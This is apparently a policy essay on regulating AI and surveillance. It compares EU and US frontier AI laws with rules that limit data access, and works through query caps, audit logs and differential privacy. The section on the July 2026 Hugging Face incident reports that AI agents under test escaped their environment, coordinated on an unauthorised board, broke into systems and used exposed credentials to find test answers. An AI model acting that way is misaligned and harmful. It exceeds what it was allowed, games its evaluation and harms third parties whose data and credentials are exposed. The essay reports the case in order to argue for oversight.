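Businesses and governments complain that Europe's rules make useful systems slow and expensive to build. EU lawmakers partly agree. The preamble to the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) says compliance has been a heavier burden than expected, because the technical standards were late and countries were slow to set up the bodies that check systems. Companies would have had to prove that they met unfinished requirements. The European Parliament voted 569 to 45 in favour of postponing the high-risk duties, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act*.

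That is a good argument for finishing the standards before enforcing them, but a weaker one for reducing the duties. Privacy International's *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm* describes the delay as part of a European shift towards deregulation under pressure from the race to develop AI. Both accounts can be true, since the EU had a practical reason to wait and some governments and companies probably welcomed the delay for other reasons.

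Human review is the most important cost for the benefits agent, and whether it is worth paying depends on how many flags are correct. Suppose the agent flags 20,000 people, checking each case takes an hour at €50, and a real overpayment averages €1,000. The checks cost €1 million. If half the flags are correct, the agency can recover €10 million. If only 1% are correct, it can recover €200,000. The checks break even when 5% of flags are correct, so an agency that cannot afford them is likely to have a very inaccurate system. Letting it skip the checks would shift the harm from its errors to the people it wrongly accused, who would number 19,800 in the 1% case.

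The calculation is less favourable for small private decisions. A 15-minute review at the same rate costs €12.50, which is more than a month's income from the Austrian customer's phone contract. Companies might respond by refusing risky customers in advance or charging everybody more. But they only have to review the refusals that people contest, and they can automate much of the explanation.

The rules also have fixed costs that do not depend on how many people a system harms. A small company that sells an accurate tool to one town must still document and test it, while a large supplier can spread that expense over hundreds of customers. The Omnibus simplifies paperwork for smaller companies and lets agencies reuse parts of their existing data protection assessments when they assess a system's effect on fundamental rights.

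Lawmakers could make Article 22 of the GDPR less burdensome without weakening its protection by exempting decisions that give people everything they asked for. Read literally, the article covers automated approvals as well as refusals, because granting a benefit also has legal effects. A cautious agency might therefore make people wait for an official to approve a valid claim.

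## Rules on access compared with rules on capability

Article 22 of the GDPR applies to a simple scoring formula as much as to the most advanced language model. Several newer laws instead impose duties on companies that develop the most powerful models, whatever people later use them for. These are capability rules, and legislators usually measure capability by the computing used in training or by the developer's revenue. Access rules, such as the Privacy Act or a warrant requirement for purchased data, restrict access to personal data.

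### What triggers the frontier AI laws

The number of additions and multiplications used to train a model gives a rough idea of how capable it will be. The preamble to the EU's AI Act, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*, calls this total "one of the relevant approximations" of capability. Under *Article 51*, as published by the European Commission, the EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros). The Commission cites an estimate that training on that scale costs tens of millions of euros. It can also designate a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk, using criteria listed on artificialintelligenceact.eu that include the model's size, its training data and the kinds of input it handles.

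California, New York and Illinois set their threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. Only a handful of models exceed it today, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

| Law | Trigger | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 operations, or designation by the Commission | Test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents |
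| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations, with extra duties for developers whose revenue exceeds $500 million a year | Publish a safety framework and transparency reports, report critical incidents within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Same as California | Much the same, but report incidents within 72 hours and file a disclosure statement with the state |
| Illinois' SB 315, from January 2027 | Same as California | Much the same as New York, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |

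New York also originally used computing to define its largest developers. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the state switched to California's revenue test and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

None of the three state laws limits which personal data a deployed system may query. *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) requires large developers to manage "catastrophic risk", which means a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A company could let a model search the medical and phone records of every Californian without creating a risk that meets that definition. The provision closest to a limit on access requires developers to publish any general restrictions on how customers may use a model, but it doesn't require them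 to ban mass surveillance.

The laws also mostly do not cover the organisations that hold the records. Under the RAISE Act, companies that only use or build on someone else's model are not frontier developers, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes. A government agency would be exempt even if it trained its own model, because the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) applies only to individuals and nongovernmental bodies. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same definition. LegiScan's summary of the Illinois law, *IL SB0315* (2026), lists provisions on audits, incident reports and whistleblowers, but none on personal data.

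The EU AI Act's definition of systemic risk includes harm to fundamental rights, so the developer of a model above the Act's threshold might have to consider whether the model makes mass surveillance easier. But this duty does not limit which files a benefits agency may open. Europeans depend on the GDPR and the AI Act's rules about particular uses for those limits.

### The case for controlling access

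An access rule can apply to any system, however simple. Sacramento's police used a monthly threshold and Robodebt divided annual wages by 26. Neither system needed any training, so SB 53 would not have affected them even if it had been in force in both places.

Computing thresholds also become less accurate as training methods improve. If the computing needed for a given ability halved every year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 6 × 10^24 in four years, below even the EU's threshold. The European Commission can adjust its threshold, and California's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year from January 2027. But California wants its definition to follow the frontier of AI development, so updates are likely to raise the threshold. Raising it makes sense for biological weapons, where the newest models are the main worry, but doesn't help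 with surveillance, because much weaker models can already sort millions of messages.

Access rules also don't require a forecast of general intelligence. A limit on how many tax files an official may open in a day is useful whether the official reads them personally or gives them to a model released in 2030, so legislators who disagree about the future of AI could still agree on the limit.

The third advantage is that auditors can check compliance from logs. If a system records every query, an auditor can count how many people it looked up and ask for the reason in a sample of cases. Outsiders have more trouble checking how much computing a company used in training, and under SB 53 the Department of Technology is to consider this difficulty when it proposes new definitions. But developers know their own computing and revenue, so they can tell in advance whether the law applies to them. Purposes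 are easier to dispute than these figures. For example, the government and the League of Women Voters are still arguing in court about whether voter checks are compatible with the reason the Social Security Administration collected its data.

### When an agent takes data without permission

Access rules bind organisations that ask for data or already hold it. They do little about an agent that breaks in, and the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is the clearest example so far.

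OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack and had made them less likely to refuse. ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’* reports that the models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the answers to the test. Hugging Face warned that the breach had exposed internal datasets and user credentials. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the hack lasted several days and that the agents coordinated it on an unauthorised message board. About 700 agents took part, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026), although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another.

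As with the Medicare breach, a rule about who may query the data could not have stopped the agents, but technical limits on access can still reduce the damage. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits its autonomous AI models also compromised credentials on other platforms* (2026) reports that the agents also found exposed credentials for four accounts on other services, two of them read-only. An intruder with a read-only account can copy data but can't alter or delete it.

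Limits on pooling help too, since they reduce what an intruder can get from one break-in. Suppose ten agencies each hold a different kind of record on everyone, and an intruder has a 10% chance of breaking into any one system. If the break-ins are independent, the intruder has a 1 in 10 billion chance of getting all ten sets of records. If the agencies pool their records in one equally secure system, the chance is 10%. Real systems share software and suppliers, so 1 in 10 billion is far too low, but the difference would still be large.

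Capability rules address the source of such an attack more directly. SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risk from using their models internally, including the risk that a model gets around their oversight. It also lists cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight as one possible cause of catastrophe. But its reporting duty might not cover what happened to Hugging Face. Most of its categories of critical incident require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The other covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, but only if this demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. New York and Illinois copied these categories. A better rule would require developers to report any unauthorised entry by their models into someone else's systems, whether or not anyone was hurt.

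The case for both kinds of rule is strong, because an agency that searches its own records and a company that loses control of an AI agent need different restraints. Laws against hacking mostly punish people who intend to break in, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended this, so frontier laws can add more than paperwork. The objection that hacking laws already cover break-ins is fairer when a legislature has time for only one bill. If the aim is to limit surveillance, that bill should be about access, because agencies can do most surveillance with permission and with models that no frontier law covers.

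### Where a limit can apply

A record usually passes through several stages before it affects anyone, and a limit can apply at each of them.

| Stage | Tool | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Not recording the data, or deleting it after a fixed time | Agencies need many of the records for ordinary work |
| Purchase | A warrant requirement or a ban on buying from brokers | Leaves out data that the agency already holds |
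| Pooling | Separate databases and purpose limitation | A later law can authorise the merger |
| Query | Permissions tied to a purpose, and caps on bulk queries | Officials can give a false purpose |
| Inference | A ban on deducing certain traits, such as religion | Outsiders can rarely see what a model deduced |
| Decision | Sign-off by a person with time to read the file | Reviewers may approve everything |
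| Action | Notice, a delay and a chance to appeal | People miss letters, and some emergencies can't wait |

Only limits at the first three stages still help after somebody has stolen the database, because a thief can ignore the rest. They are also the least selective, since deleting a record prevents good uses as well as bad ones. Limits on queries let an agency keep useful records without letting its staff or software search them freely. Limits on inference are probably the hardest to enforce, because a model given someone's messages may use their religion as a factor without ever stating it.

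### Tools for enforcing the limits

The simplest way to tie permission to a purpose is to put a gateway, a program that checks every request, between the agent and the records. Each request includes a case number and a purpose. The gateway checks that the case is open and that it involves the person whose records are requested, then returns only the fields that the purpose requires. An agent investigating fraud might see wages and claim dates but no medical notes. An official could still open a sham case, so a different office should issue the case numbers and inspect some of the cases at random.

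Query caps limit how many people's records an agent can reach in a given period. A cap should count people rather than queries, because a single query can return a million rows. It should also apply to the whole agency, because hundreds of cooperating agents, as in the attack on Hugging Face, can get round almost any cap if each has its own allowance.

A tamper-evident log makes it hard to hide a logged query. The software computes a short fingerprint of each entry, called a hash, and includes it in the next entry before computing that entry's hash. If someone alters an old entry, its hash changes and no longer matches the copy in the next entry. An administrator could recompute every later hash to cover up the change, so the agency should send the latest hash to an outside body each day. The log can't record queries that bypass the gateway.

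Expiring credentials work for one task and a short time. They would stop an intruder from using old keys, such as the exposed one that OpenAI's agents used at Victoria's health department. They are less useful against a fast agent. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions over roughly two and a half days, or nearly 300 an hour, so an agent could do a lot of damage even with a credential that lasts an hour.

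Sometimes an agency can get an answer without receiving the record. A benefits office that needs to know whether someone earns more than $30,000 could ask the tax office, which would reply yes or no. But the benefits office could repeat the question with different amounts. With 17 questions that each halve the range, it could find the exact salary, to the dollar, of anyone earning up to $131,072. Rules that allow only yes-or-no answers therefore also need to limit how many questions an agency can ask about each person.

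For statistics, a method called differential privacy adds random noise to each answer. Take two databases, *D* and *D′*, that are identical except for one person's record. A method *M* of answering questions is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible answers *S*:

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*]

Under differential privacy, adding or removing one person's record can change the probability of any answer by a factor of at most e^ε, so a smaller ε gives stronger privacy. For a count, the usual method is to add random noise with an average size of 1/ε. An ε of 0.1 limits that change to about 11%, and the count will typically be wrong by about 10. An error of 10 hardly matters in a count of 4,000 late claims, but it hides whether a particular person claimed late. Each further question weakens the guarantee, because the values of ε add up. After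 100 such questions the total is 10, and one person's record could change the probability of a given set of answers by a factor of up to about 22,000, which is almost no protection. An agency also cannot use differential privacy to identify a suspected fraudster, since the method is designed to hide individuals.

### A fraud agent with a daily limit

Suppose a benefits agency has 10 million recipients, of whom 2% are overpaid. Its AI agent flags 90% of the overpaid recipients and 3% of everyone else. The law lets the agent open the files of up to 20,000 people each working day, and a person must sign off on every flag before the agency acts. Each reviewer may sign off on at most 15 cases a day, which allows half an hour for each.

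At 20,000 people a day, searching everyone would take 500 working days, or about two years. Each day's group would include 400 people who are overpaid, and the agent would flag 360 of them. It would also wrongly flag 588 of the other 19,600. The agency would need 64 reviewers to deal with these 948 flags a day, only 38% of which would be correct.

| | No query cap | Cap of 20,000 people a day |
|---|---|---|
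| Time to search everyone | As little as one day | 500 working days |
| Flags to review each day | 474,000 | 948 |
| Reviewers needed to keep up | 31,600 | 64 |
| Files that someone could read by hijacking the agent for a day | 10 million | 20,000 |

The sign-off quota alone would stop the agency from acting on all 474,000 flags at once, since 64 reviewers would need about two years to clear them. Without the cap, though, the agent would have read all 10 million files on the first day, and somebody could use what it found for another purpose.

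A cap without a quota would also be weak. One official could approve all 948 flags in an eight-hour day by spending 30 seconds on each. The quota makes this illegal and easy to detect, although it can't ensure that anyone reads carefully. And if the cap applied to each agent separately, 700 agents could open 14 million files in a day, more than the agency has.

An agency with only ten reviewers could sign off 150 cases a day. To avoid a backlog, the agent would have to slow down to about 3,200 people a day, and a full search would take more than 12 years. The agency would do better to search only where it had some evidence. If it looked only at people whose pay for a particular fortnight didn't match their claim, and 30% of them were really overpaid, 93% of the flags would be correct at the same error rates. The ten reviewers would confirm about 139 overpayments a day, compared with 57 if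 the agent searched everybody. Finding the mismatches would still mean comparing everyone's records, but the tax office could do this with two or three fields and return only the mismatches, so the agent would never open most people's files.

### Lost benefits, security exemptions and enforcement

Critics can object that query caps delay useful work. In the example, overpaid recipients would wait a year on average before the agent reached their files, and some of their debts would grow in the meantime. The cost of the reviewers is a weaker objection. If reviewers cost €50 an hour and each overpayment is €1,000, as assumed for the European fraud agent, reviewing all 474,000 flags would cost about €12 million and recover up to €180 million.

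These limits would hinder other uses more. Noise of 10 would hide a rare side effect that had harmed five patients, so medical researchers sometimes need the actual records. They could work inside a secure system that lets them take out results but not files. Police searching for a missing child can't wait for tomorrow's allowance, so the gateway needs an emergency override that immediately notifies an outside inspector. A legislature could also set a higher cap for searches that can only lead to payments, such as a search for people who haven't claimed money they are owed. Errors in these searches do less harm, although the searches still expose files to misuse.

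Governments usually exempt their security agencies from both kinds of rule. All three state laws exclude lawful activity of the federal government from the risks developers must manage. SB 53 also doesn't apply if it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, so an agreement with the Pentagon could override it. The agencies have a fair reason to keep their targets secret from the public, but an inspector with a security clearance could still read the query logs, and a second agency could hold one of two keys needed for a bulk search. The exemption should also end when a security agency passes data to the police. Otherwise the police can avoid the limits on their own searches by asking for the agency's results.

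The frontier laws' penalties are small. A fine of $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large developer. In Illinois only the attorney general can enforce the law, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026), and New York's law gives individuals no new right to sue. Fines would deter a government agency even less, because it pays them with public money.

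Illinois has an audit rule that would work well for limits on access. From 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor each year and give the auditor access to unredacted documents. The auditor and the developer may have no financial interest in each other, the fee can't depend on the result, and the developer must publish a redacted report within 30 days. A legislature could apply the same conditions to agencies that run AI agents on population records, and auditors could use query logs as their main evidence.

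Cities could also adopt access rules for their own police, although some state laws may restrict this. SB 53 blocks only local rules about how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. The Illinois law more broadly reserves AI regulation to the state, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). A city there might have more success limiting who may search its databases than regulating AI, since a limit on searches doesn't need to mention AI.

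If an agency may open at most 20,000 files, a gateway can enforce that cap by refusing the next one, without waiting for a lawsuit. But whoever controls the gateway can also raise the cap, so a body outside the agency should control the setting, and any change should be recorded in a log that the agency can't edit.
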